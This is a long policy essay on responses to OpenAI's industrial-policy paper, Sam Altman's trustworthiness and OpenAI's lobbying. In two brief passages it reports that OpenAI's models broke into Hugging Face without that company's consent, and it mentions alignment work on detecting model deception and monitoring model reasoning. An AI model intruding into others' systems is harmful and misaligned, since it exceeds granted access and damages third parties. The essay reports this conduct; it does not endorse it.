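Critics on the left and right both expect large AI companies to capture the bodies that supervise them. Nemitz complains that OpenAI's proposals are "largely market-friendly and non-binding" and wants duties that companies cannot refuse. Crews says that grants, partnerships and incentive programmes are "prone to capture and cartelization" and wants government to stop offering them.

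The left thinks capture starts with private wealth, which buys influence however small the government is. Free-market critics think it starts with official discretion, because there is no point lobbying for a subsidy or licence that officials can't grant. Both are partly right, since companies lobby for favours but also against rules, as OpenAI did with SB 1047.

Thierer's best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn argued in 1971 that regulators come to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later put him in charge of the board, and Kahn, a lifelong Democrat, worked with Congress to abolish it. But Congress left airline safety regulation in place. This history is a strong argument against letting officials decide who may compete, but a much weaker one against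 safety audits.

It also suggests that the two camps could both oppose subsidies and equity stakes that officials negotiate with individual companies. A tax or safety rule that applies to every comparable company leaves officials with fewer favours to trade. Crews and Nemitz would still disagree about how much to regulate, since Crews would object to the added regulation and Nemitz would want more.

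### When markets are not enough

OpenAI says in its paper that public-private collaboration "should stave off regulatory capture and centralized control", a passage quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*. Organisations outside government would test new approaches, and governments would then expand the ones that worked. Testing first is a sensible partial answer to Hayek's objection to central planning, since a failed pilot costs less than a failed national programme. It does little to prevent regulatory capture, because AI companies could run the pilots and then lobby the officials who judge them.

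The post on a conservative Patheos blog argues that a free market would give people more power over AI than OpenAI's "democratic process". It reasons that consumers and investors could refuse to pay for AI, whereas industrial policy would advance it even if they refused. This is a good argument against subsidies, but a worker cannot cancel an AI system that an employer has bought, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

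OpenAI defends intervention by arguing that new technologies can create risks that existing institutions cannot manage. Crews replies that OpenAI praises markets in theory but overrides them in practice. OpenAI's argument is thin because it doesn't explain why markets would fail. Economists' standard explanation is that companies take too many risks when other people would suffer the harm. A developer that delays a model for six months of safety work pays for the delay and may lose customers to a rival, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

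Crews would control such risks through private insurance and contracts, and Abduramanov through legal liability for actual harm. Both methods work well for ordinary damage, because a company that expects to pay for its mistakes will try to avoid them, but they work badly when the damage could exceed the company's assets. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised public money for part of the damage.

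Crews opposes shielding AI contractors in this way, and a consistent free-market policy would not shield AI developers either. Legislators could go further and require developers to insure against catastrophic harm before releasing a model. Insurers, rather than officials, would then judge and price the risk, and a developer that found no insurer could not release its model. This requirement would still need a binding law, and it could restrict OpenAI more than the audits in its own paper.

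## Readers who thought the paper worth taking seriously

The paper's friendlier readers think government is already late in taking on the work OpenAI lists, while free-market critics want it to stay out of most of that work. Most of the friendlier readers distrust OpenAI too, but they find the list useful regardless of who wrote it.

### Late governments and old ideas

Nathan Gardels, who edits Noema, blames American politicians for leaving a technology company to propose these policies. He describes a "supine Congress" and a Democratic Party "bereft of fresh ideas", and wants politicians to take over OpenAI's proposals and rework them in the general interest. He likes the public wealth fund best, because he expects income to shift to those who "own the robots", and the richest 10% of Americans already hold 93% of shares.

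Gardels is wary of Big Tech but thinks a self-interested company can still take a position worth supporting. His example is Anthropic, which resisted the Pentagon's use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI, which risked very little by publishing a list of proposals, while Anthropic stood to lose a customer.

Gardels also exaggerates how little others had done. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes ideas from elected officials, candidates and scholars that range from more generous unemployment insurance to a tax code that doesn't speed up automation. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* calls the bills before Congress "first steps". His claim that OpenAI's paper is more comprehensive is better supported, because these other efforts deal with jobs and leave out most of what the paper's safety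 half covers.

Lucia Velasco, a development-bank economist, agrees that governments are behind. She told Goldman that most still treat AI as "a technology problem" when it is "a structural economic shift". She values the paper for bringing the subject to officials' attention, but it doesn't settle what they should do, and she wanted others to finish the discussion OpenAI had begun.

Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI policy in 2023 and 2024, told Goldman that OpenAI deserves credit for "putting this on paper". But she said the nine forums the Senate held on AI in those years, the first of which Altman attended, had covered the same ground. The passages on worker voice and public-private partnerships reminded her of policy frameworks from Unesco or the OECD. "The ideas are not wrong," she said, but she thinks the paper lacks "real mechanisms to achieve them".

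The examples Feliz gave are among the vaguest parts of the paper, and she did not mention the wealth fund or the 32-hour week. Her complaint about mechanisms is harder to answer. Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 to extend unemployment benefits. Benefits now usually last up to 26 weeks, but under the bill they could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. OpenAI's adaptive safety net has the same structure but specifies no such numbers for legislators to debate.

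Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) defends publishing such ideas before they can pass. Republicans have spent decades cutting taxes on capital, and the top rate on capital gains is 20%, compared with 37% on wages. OpenAI's tax ideas would therefore become viable only if AI disrupted the economy badly enough to reshape political coalitions. But Congress can move fast in an emergency, as it did with the bank rescue of 2008 and pandemic relief in 2020.

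The pandemic also showed the problems with improvising. Congress wanted to replace the wages people had lost, but many states ran their unemployment systems on computers too old to work out individual amounts, so it settled on a flat $600 a week. That left many low-paid workers with more than they had earned and many better-paid workers with much less. This supports OpenAI's suggestion that government first make existing programmes work at scale. It also partly answers Anton Leicht, who saw the size of the proposals as cover for blocking smaller ones. A plan that cannot pass today may still be useful in a crisis if somebody has worked out the details by then.

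### Help for everyone who loses a job

The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, advises taking OpenAI's recommendations "with a grain of salt" because the company needs the whole economy to adopt AI, but it endorses the safety-net proposal.

The main evidence for Searchlight's advice to help all unemployed workers, whether or not AI took their jobs, comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It offered income support and training, but applicants had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of the layoff. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials then approved none of the 26 applications they received over more than six years. Congress later loosened the rules, but from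 2004 to 2006 the programme still covered only about 130,000 workers a year, while competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early and mid-2000s. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

A test of cause takes time, and some workers waited years for help. The test also gives officials an easy way to cut a programme without repealing it. Officials approved 81% of applications in 1980 but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Even in ordinary years, a worker's chance of approval depended partly on which investigator handled the application.

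Some investigators approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did. The economist Benjamin Hyman tested whether the help worked by comparing similar workers who differed mainly in which investigator handled their petition. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during the course but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The training was worthwhile, but the eligibility test kept most of the people who needed it from getting it.

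AI would make the test even harder to apply, because nobody counts the tasks that software takes over, whereas customs officers count imports. Suppose an insurer installs an AI system for handling claims, loses a large client in the same month and dismisses 40 of its 100 clerks. No investigator could say which of the 40 lost their jobs to AI. Equitable Growth also objects on grounds of fairness that a well-paid worker displaced by AI could receive far more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason.

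There is still a case for some targeting. A clerk whose whole occupation is shrinking will find it harder to get similar work than one whose employer went bankrupt. Equitable Growth would give workers in shrinking occupations extra help on top of a programme for everyone.

Searchlight's one complaint about OpenAI's version is the phrase "industry-specific displacement", which it thinks recalls the old eligibility rules. But OpenAI lists industry figures among the measures that could trigger the extra support, not as a test of who receives it. The loss of half a million office jobs would raise national unemployment by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a trigger based on the national rate alone would probably miss it. Figures for one industry could instead trigger payments to everyone who is out of work. OpenAI should have said whether it meant this.

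The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* reaches Searchlight's conclusion with a shorter argument, which is that nobody knows whom AI will displace and unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states. But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the complicated application deters even people who qualify, and that some of the workers AI could affect would not qualify at all. The clearest gap is graduates who never found a job, because the insurance pays people who have lost one. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* cites an Anthropic analysis from March 2026 that found little effect on unemployment so far but some signs of slower hiring of young workers in exposed occupations. If AI harms workers mainly by slowing such hiring, OpenAI's broader mix of cash, food assistance and training would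 help more than better unemployment insurance alone.

Will Raderman, who co-wrote the paper Searchlight relies on, is also wary of choosing people's next jobs for them. In the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*, he warns against tying retraining money to healthcare when faster-growing industries may emerge. He wants workers to choose from several kinds of training, and officials to move funds away from courses that fail. His argument counts against OpenAI's plan to steer displaced workers into care and teaching, unless those jobs are one option among many.

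### Bargaining with data

The warmest response came from a researcher who studies data leverage, the bargaining power people have because AI companies need the data they produce. Writing on the day the paper came out, the researcher thought that many of its twenty ideas were good and that several would strengthen one another.

Worker voice is the best example. A company that introduces an AI system needs to know how often the system is wrong, and its staff are usually the people who can tell. At a call centre, experienced agents would notice and correct the AI when it quoted the wrong refund policy. Even if the developer has plenty of text to train on, it needs those corrections to judge whether the system works in that job. If the agents jointly withheld them, managers would know much less about how often the system was wrong.

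This gives workers a source of power that labour critics of the paper mostly overlooked, and it could last for a while even if AI did much of the work. But it is weaker than it looks, because the employer normally owns what staff produce at work and can make checking the AI part of the job. American law protects workers who go on strike, but generally not those who stay at work and refuse one of their tasks. Call-centre agents would therefore need a union contract or a new law to use this power safely.

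OpenAI's "trust stack" could give similar leverage to writers and artists. The methods for tracing an AI system's output could also record what a model was trained on, which would help people show that a developer had used their work and ask for payment. OpenAI did not suggest this use, and it is defending itself in court against authors and news publishers who say it used their work without permission.

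### Whether the author matters

Most of these readers believed that a proposal's merits do not depend on who made it. A tax on capital gains would raise the same revenue whether Sam Altman or Bernie Sanders proposed it. Even Kevin Callinan, writing for an Irish trade union, was willing to engage with many of the paper's ideas.

The argument works better for claims that outsiders can check than for those they have to take on trust. OpenAI expects AI systems to advance from tasks that take hours to projects that take months. It knows more about its unreleased models than outsiders do, but it also gains if investors believe the forecast. Policymakers can avoid relying on the forecast by preferring ideas that make sense whether or not it comes true. An automatic safety net is one, because the extra support costs little until job losses pass the threshold. Subsidies for new power plants are riskier,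 because taxpayers would have spent the money even if the demand from data centres never came.

Searchlight also sees a tactical reason to welcome the paper, since lawmakers can hold OpenAI to it. If the company lobbied against a bill requiring audits of the most capable models, the bill's sponsor could read out OpenAI's proposal and ask what had changed. Nathan Calvin of Encode had already done something similar on launch day, when he contrasted the paper with the election spending of OpenAI's executives.

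Searchlight believes that OpenAI has put itself on record in support of an American Grid Infrastructure Fund, which a Searchlight fellow had proposed on the principle that AI companies should pay into the system. But the wording limits how firmly OpenAI can be held to that position. OpenAI said that data centres should pay their own way and also asked for credits and subsidies, so a lobbyist could quote either half.

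Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks most of the proposals are good but doubts that companies like OpenAI will follow through. He expects the paper to be abandoned, like Google's motto "Don't be evil", as soon as "shareholder rights prevail over social rights". The motto's history is a little more encouraging than he suggests. Thousands of Google employees cited it in a 2018 letter opposing the company's work on a Pentagon drone project. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. The motto had some influence while organised employees were prepared to invoke it, but it did not bind the company permanently. A law would have been harder to abandon, and most of OpenAI's economic proposals would need one anyway.

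Critics make a stronger case when they point to what the paper leaves out than when they doubt OpenAI's sincerity. Someone who judges twenty ideas on their merits may approve of most of them and never notice what is missing. Salvaggio describes this as OpenAI trying to "consolidate the policy imagination". *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, by a university librarian, makes the point more sympathetically. The librarian considers the paper "sincere and strategic at the same time" and urges people to read all 13 pages. But OpenAI names libraries as places where people could use AI, gives them no part in governing it, and says almost nothing about copyright or licensing.

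The librarian also finds little about what would give people purpose if work mattered less, but OpenAI gains nothing from leaving that out. It is more suspicious that OpenAI left open who would pay for the wealth fund. Gardels points out that Altman had already suggested elsewhere that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. At the $852 billion valuation Searchlight gives, OpenAI would owe about $21 billion in shares in the first year. If the fund sold none of its shares, it would own roughly 22% of OpenAI after a decade.

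The practical remedy is to compare OpenAI's list with lists by people with different interests. The librarian notes that OpenAI has no plan for people who want to contest an AI system's decision about a job or a benefit. The AFL-CIO's agenda already included a right of appeal, at least for decisions at work.

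## Whether Sam Altman can be trusted: the New Yorker investigation

To judge the twenty ideas on their merits, readers had to set aside who was offering them. That became harder on launch day, when *The New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The two reporters spent a year and a half on it, according to the blog post *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*. They interviewed more than 100 people. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview about the article, Farrow said they had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking.

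The investigation also drew on internal documents. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* describes seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel files that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, compiled for the board. Tech Brew mentions more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

### What the board alleged

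In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Employees and investors backed him, and he was chief executive again within days. People in Silicon Valley wondered for years whether the board had proof of one serious act. Marantz told WNYC that it did not, and that Sutskever's case was built on many smaller incidents. For example, Altman had allegedly offered the same job to two people and misled colleagues about safety requirements.

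The incident most relevant to a paper about audits and incident reports began when Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours and did not mention the breach. Board member Tasha McCauley learned of it only because an employee pulled her aside as she left a meeting.

The board's distrust was already public by 2026. Fortune (2024) quoted Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, as saying that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She also accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board. Fortune (2025) summarised similar doubts from Sutskever and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer. Farrow and Marantz added the documents and many more witnesses.

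Altman disputes parts of this account and says he cannot remember others. People on a call after his dismissal said the board pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." He says he does not recall saying this. After his return, OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation but released no report. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined later had received oral briefings on it. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

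OpenAI's charter said that if another careful project came close to human-level AI, the company would stop competing with it and help it instead. According to Amodei's notes, he put this clause at the top of his safety demands when Microsoft was preparing to invest in 2019, and Altman agreed to protect it. Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

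Several of the main witnesses now compete with Altman. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati have their own AI companies. But Amodei and Sutskever wrote their notes and memos while they still worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever, a co-founder, had a great deal to lose. The reporters also spent months investigating rivals' lurid claims about Altman's private life, some of them pushed by intermediaries of Elon Musk, and found nothing to support them.

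### The superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and warned that failure to solve alignment could lead to human extinction. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", potentially worth more than $1 billion.

Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that it got 1–2% of the company's computing power, the same figure Salvaggio cites. The researchers believed they got old chips because OpenAI was keeping the better ones for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Weeks later, Altman announced a safety committee that he would help lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

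The two percentages are not quite comparable, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the four people estimated a share of everything the company had. If its computing power had tripled in the meantime, 20% of the old total would have been about 7% of the new one. OpenAI had also set the team a four-year goal, so it might have planned to supply more later. These points could narrow the gap, but a company on schedule would have had no reason to call the promise unrealistic, as Murati reportedly did. OpenAI also dissolved the team after ten months, so the team would get no more.

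By then the promise had already helped OpenAI by giving researchers who worried about safety a reason to stay. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool". Mowshowitz is angriest about this. Someone once offered to fund a company he was planning and then, after he had given up other opportunities for it, told him the terms were unrealistic. That experience may colour his tone, but he is right that people who rely on a promise lose something when the other side drops it, even if the promise was too generous.

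An OpenAI alignment researcher known online as roon replied that the work had not stopped and still had plenty of computing power. He said the reason a team dissolves usually "has more to do with people than functions". Asked whether anyone still worked on the danger to humanity as a whole, he said they did, "no more or less than the original superalignment team". He listed work on detecting deceptive behaviour, getting models to confess to it, and supervising their written reasoning.

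This is a good answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI gave up on alignment. A company spokesman encouraged that belief when he told the reporters that existential safety was "not, like, a thing", but roon is better placed to know than the spokesman. However, roon did not say that the superalignment team ever received its 20%. He also gave no figure for the present programme, so outsiders cannot tell whether it comes close to the original pledge. Mowshowitz does not believe that OpenAI has honoured its commitments on alignment.

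### Reading the article and the paper together

In the same post in which he rejected OpenAI's new deal, Mowshowitz answered the magazine's headline question with "No trust". He found the article mostly fair and consistent with his own earlier reporting on the board, but he placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and would have cut some passages. He also believed Altman over Musk about how the two fell out.

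He also noted that Altman had once given the same answer to the headline question. In 2023, Altman told an interviewer that nobody should trust one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, and when he returned, most of its members were gone.

Salvaggio suggests that the paper "perhaps" continues a pattern from the profile, in which Altman privately contradicts his public statements. Mother Jones (2026), whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, said the recommendations felt like "a desperate PR move" and pointed to the profile's finding that Altman welcomed regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the profile and the policy paper in one short item without drawing a conclusion.

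Manton (2026), in *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, thought that the article did not come together and that it dismissed some of its most interesting details as rumour as soon as it introduced them. Four days after the article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Manton then decided to publish his criticism because he felt that the rhetoric around AI had become too extreme.

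In a blog post after the attack, Altman called the article inflammatory but apologised to people he had hurt, and said he was not proud of how he had dealt with the old board, according to Kotova, writing for the financial news site Oninvest. Dataconomy reported that he also admitted to being "conflict-averse", which is close to Farrow's own explanation. Farrow said that Altman reads what the person across the table wants and tells them he wants it too, though Farrow did not think him especially Machiavellian.

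The paper offers something to unions, safety researchers, small businesses and power companies, which could reflect the same habit of telling different people different things. However, publishing makes this harder, because all of them can read the same paper. Altman could not plausibly claim to have forgotten that OpenAI proposed higher taxes on capital, as he could with a conversation. The vague passages still leave room for the habit, because each reader can assume that OpenAI means the version they would like.

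### From broken promises to this paper

The critics argue that OpenAI made a specific public promise about safety, benefited from it and did not keep it. Altman led the company then and still does, so they think readers should expect it to drop its newer promises when they become inconvenient.

This argument applies only weakly to the paper, which contains few promises. OpenAI pledged research grants, a workshop and up to $1 million in API credits. Those credits are worth roughly a thousandth of what the superalignment team might have received, and they take almost nothing away from paying customers, so OpenAI had little reason to break the pledge. If the researchers are right, the superalignment promise failed because OpenAI could earn money by using the same chips elsewhere.

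The record therefore gives most reason to doubt proposals that would be expensive for OpenAI and that nobody could force it to carry out. These include the call for long-term charitable giving and, unless a regulator enforces it, the principle that data centres should pay their own way on energy. Mission-aligned governance is the most doubtful, because OpenAI has already changed its structure. Altman told early recruits that it would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to join. The nonprofit now owns about 26% of a for-profit company, and all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board.

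Adrien Ecoffet, who led the researchers on the paper, told sceptics that their doubts were reasonable. "I realize that at this stage these are just words," he wrote, adding that "we have to start with something". There is no reason to think he was insincere. But Leike and Sutskever were sincere about superalignment too and still did not get the chips, so the researchers' good faith is weak evidence of what management will fund.

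Most of the paper's ideas would need a law, and Altman's honesty has hardly any bearing on whether they would work. If Congress raised the corporate tax rate, OpenAI would owe the tax on any profits whether or not Altman had meant what he said. An automatic increase in unemployment benefits would depend on state governments and their computers, so distrust of Altman gives a legislator no reason to reject it.

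Honesty does matter for laws that rely on a company to report on itself. In the India case, the directors were entitled to know about the missed review but learned of it by chance. An incident-reporting law would have the same weakness if OpenAI decided what counted as an incident and nobody could check. Legislators could give inspectors access to internal records, penalise false reports and protect employees who come forward. SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, would have protected whistleblowers. The risk of dishonest reporting is a reason to write a stricter law for all developers, because a regulator cannot know in advance which chief executive will be candid.

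OpenAI's requests for public money also depend on what it tells officials. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised one official evidence but never provided it. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. Congress could still subsidise the grid expansion OpenAI wants, but it should get its forecasts of electricity demand from a source other than OpenAI.

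### Character or regulation

By October Altman was giving interviews again, and he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Aronoff, who sees interest in Altman's character as a distraction from regulating his company, thought the remark was bad but the attention to it worse. The New Republic also ran her article under the headline *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*

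Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) had made a similar case in April, a week after the investigation appeared. The socialist magazine said the AI industry would demand scale, speed and freedom from the public interest "no matter who wears the industry crown". A more scrupulous chief executive would face the same investors and rivals as Altman, and might find that safety researchers and paying customers needed the same chips. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review wrote that "each constraint works exactly until the moment it would actually bind", citing OpenAI's nonprofit status, its board and the superalignment pledge.

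Aronoff is right that deciding whether Altman can be trusted would settle very little about policy. The 2023 board took the most direct action it could by dismissing him, but it could not make the dismissal last. Even if it had, later boards would have had to decide how much to spend on safety with no law to guide them.

Some critics used the evidence about Altman's character to argue for regulation. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, asked readers of the investigation whether they would want Altman alone to decide on releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. He wants outside review of such decisions. Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter used the article similarly, to argue against an investor who was content to leave releases to whoever ran the company. Both writers use the evidence about Altman to illustrate a general danger. Their argument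 would still apply if he were replaced, because the next chief executive could be worse and the public would have no say in the choice.

Altman's blog post supports the same conclusion, saying that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". If voters and courts can overrule OpenAI, they have less need to trust Altman. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agreed with his statement but objected that OpenAI had fought legislators who tried to regulate it.

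## Whether OpenAI's lobbying and later conduct match the paper

Platformer's objection concerns OpenAI's conduct, which outsiders can check more easily than Altman's intentions. Soon after the launch, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, suggested a way to check it in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He called the paper a "cynical comms document" at odds with OpenAI's real influence on politics, and told the company to "take costly actions to prove me wrong". He did not dislike the ideas, and told Fortune that the paper was "a real improvement" on earlier documents that were "even more floaty and high-level".

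Daniel Eth, another critic, agreed with Calvin and asked readers to put themselves in a politician's place. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders were spending tens of millions of dollars to block AI regulation while publishing words in favour of it. Adrien Ecoffet, the OpenAI researcher who had conceded that the paper was only words so far, added that the company would "need to do much more for this to really pay off".

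Mowshowitz said that to convince him, OpenAI would have to put enough money and influence behind these policies to risk antagonising people like David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, or the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank. This is a sensible test, because a company that did not mean what it wrote would be unlikely to take that risk.

Critics often group together the conduct of OpenAI, its executives and Microsoft. OpenAI is fully responsible for its own lobbying and partly responsible for large political donations by its president, who helps run it. It has little responsibility for the conduct of Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI but lobbies for itself.

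### The California bill OpenAI opposed

The most awkward precedent for the paper is SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Salvaggio compares the bill's provisions with OpenAI's proposals, and several match closely.

SB 1047 required outside audits of the most advanced models, while OpenAI asks government to develop audit standards and encourage a profession of auditors. Both the bill and the paper include incident reporting. The bill's public computing cluster, CalCompute, would have served startups, researchers and community groups, many of the people OpenAI's proposed right to AI is meant to serve. The bill also protected whistleblowers and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, neither of which is among OpenAI's twenty ideas.

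According to Nemitz, OpenAI said at the time that the bill threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It also argued that Congress should handle such risks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision. After the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto it.

Salvaggio accepts that OpenAI may have objected to regulation by a state, or to details of the bill, more than to its goals. An objection to state regulation is consistent with a paper addressed to Washington, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later support for safety laws in three states. The bill's liability provisions may better explain OpenAI's opposition. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes how Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped those provisions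 and concentrated on transparency. OpenAI eventually supported that law. This explanation is a guess, however, because liability was not among the main reasons OpenAI gave in 2024.

### SB 53 and the subpoenas

OpenAI did not support SB 53 while the legislature was debating it. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with other frameworks in place of its own rules (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A developer that had signed the European Union's code of practice, as OpenAI had, might then have met California's requirements without doing more.

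nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, calls this "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks whichever rules suit it best. There is a reasonable case for avoiding duplicate paperwork if the rules are equally strict. The danger is that companies would choose a voluntary framework over a law that the state could enforce.

Calvin's more serious allegation is that OpenAI used intimidation to undermine SB 53 and used its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext for targeting critics. OpenAI had subpoenaed documents from Encode and implied that Musk secretly funded the group. OpenAI replied that Encode's intervention on Musk's side in the case raised fair questions about its funding. That would explain asking Encode about Musk, but Calvin said the subpoena also covered his communications about SB 53. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed more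 nonprofits than people first realised.

The subpoenas are documented, but OpenAI's purpose in issuing them is disputed. Whatever the purpose, a small group that has to hire lawyers after criticising a company may hesitate to criticise it again. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's invitation to everyone to "challenge" OpenAI's ideas.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI later came to support it, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company described this as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". An expert told the magazine that supporting the law might also hinder OpenAI's competitors and help it reassure regulators, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. The law already applied to OpenAI, so supporting it required little more of the company, though it does make lobbying for repeal harder.

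### European rules and Microsoft's secrecy clause

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its voluntary code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it. Nemitz cites an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had shaped the code. He says their influence weakened it on copyright and discrimination. In 2023, Altman threatened that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but said days later that it had no plans to.

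This record shows OpenAI resisting regulation, but it does not contradict the paper very directly, because none of the twenty ideas concerns copyright or discrimination. OpenAI also eventually signed the code, and OpenAI (2026) points out in its June policy agenda that it was the first American company to do so. A company can lobby to soften a rule and then follow it, as most regulated companies do.

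Nemitz's best-documented example of doublespeak is the data-centre secrecy clause that Microsoft and a trade group secured in EU law. The final text differed from the industry's proposal by only a couple of words. Ten legal scholars warned that the clause might breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. But Nemitz gives no evidence that OpenAI took part.

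In its June agenda, published two months after the paper, OpenAI supports rules requiring "transparency around water, electricity, and government agreements", which partly meets what Nemitz wanted. But it also asks for exceptions to protect security, commercial sensitivities and trade secrets. The EU clause also relies on commercial confidentiality. If a data centre's owner could treat its electricity use as commercially sensitive, the public would learn no more under OpenAI's version than under Microsoft's. The policy would work only if lawmakers required owners to disclose the basic figures without exception.

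OpenAI is clearer about who should pay for data centres' energy. It promises to cover its own energy costs, and it supports "large load tariffs", electricity rates that make data centres pay for the extra costs they create. State regulators could already adopt such tariffs. In April OpenAI had stated only the principle.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Critics distrusted the paper mainly because of the super PAC Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave it $12.5 million that year, according to Gizmodo. Together they gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC.

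Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to write and follow safety plans for catastrophic risks. The original bill also required outside audits, but legislators removed them after the industry objected, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the law before OpenAI published its paper. On launch day, Calvin told Fortune he hoped the paper meant an end to attacks on politicians promoting the same policies as OpenAI, and gave Bores as an example.

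The attacks continued as Bores ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

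Leading the Future therefore defeated the sponsor but not his policy. The spending could still have worked as a warning to other legislators. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built a huge fund to punish candidates who wanted regulation. A state legislator considering an audit bill would remember the $8.1 million more easily than a sentence about audits in a 13-page paper. That sum is eight times the cash OpenAI later gave to all the research projects that grew out of the paper.

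### How far OpenAI is responsible for the super PAC

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates. It also said that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* gives reasons to doubt how separate OpenAI and the super PAC were. OpenAI confirms that Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future. People in AI policy believe he also picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run it, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work and that "the corporate funders all have a say".

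Leading the Future says that neither it nor its affiliates ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders make all the decisions. Leamer, who heads an affiliated group, may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, the company's president. If so, OpenAI itself gave no money, but Leamer regarded a donation from its president as a donation from the company. A politician would probably see it the same way, as Eth argues.

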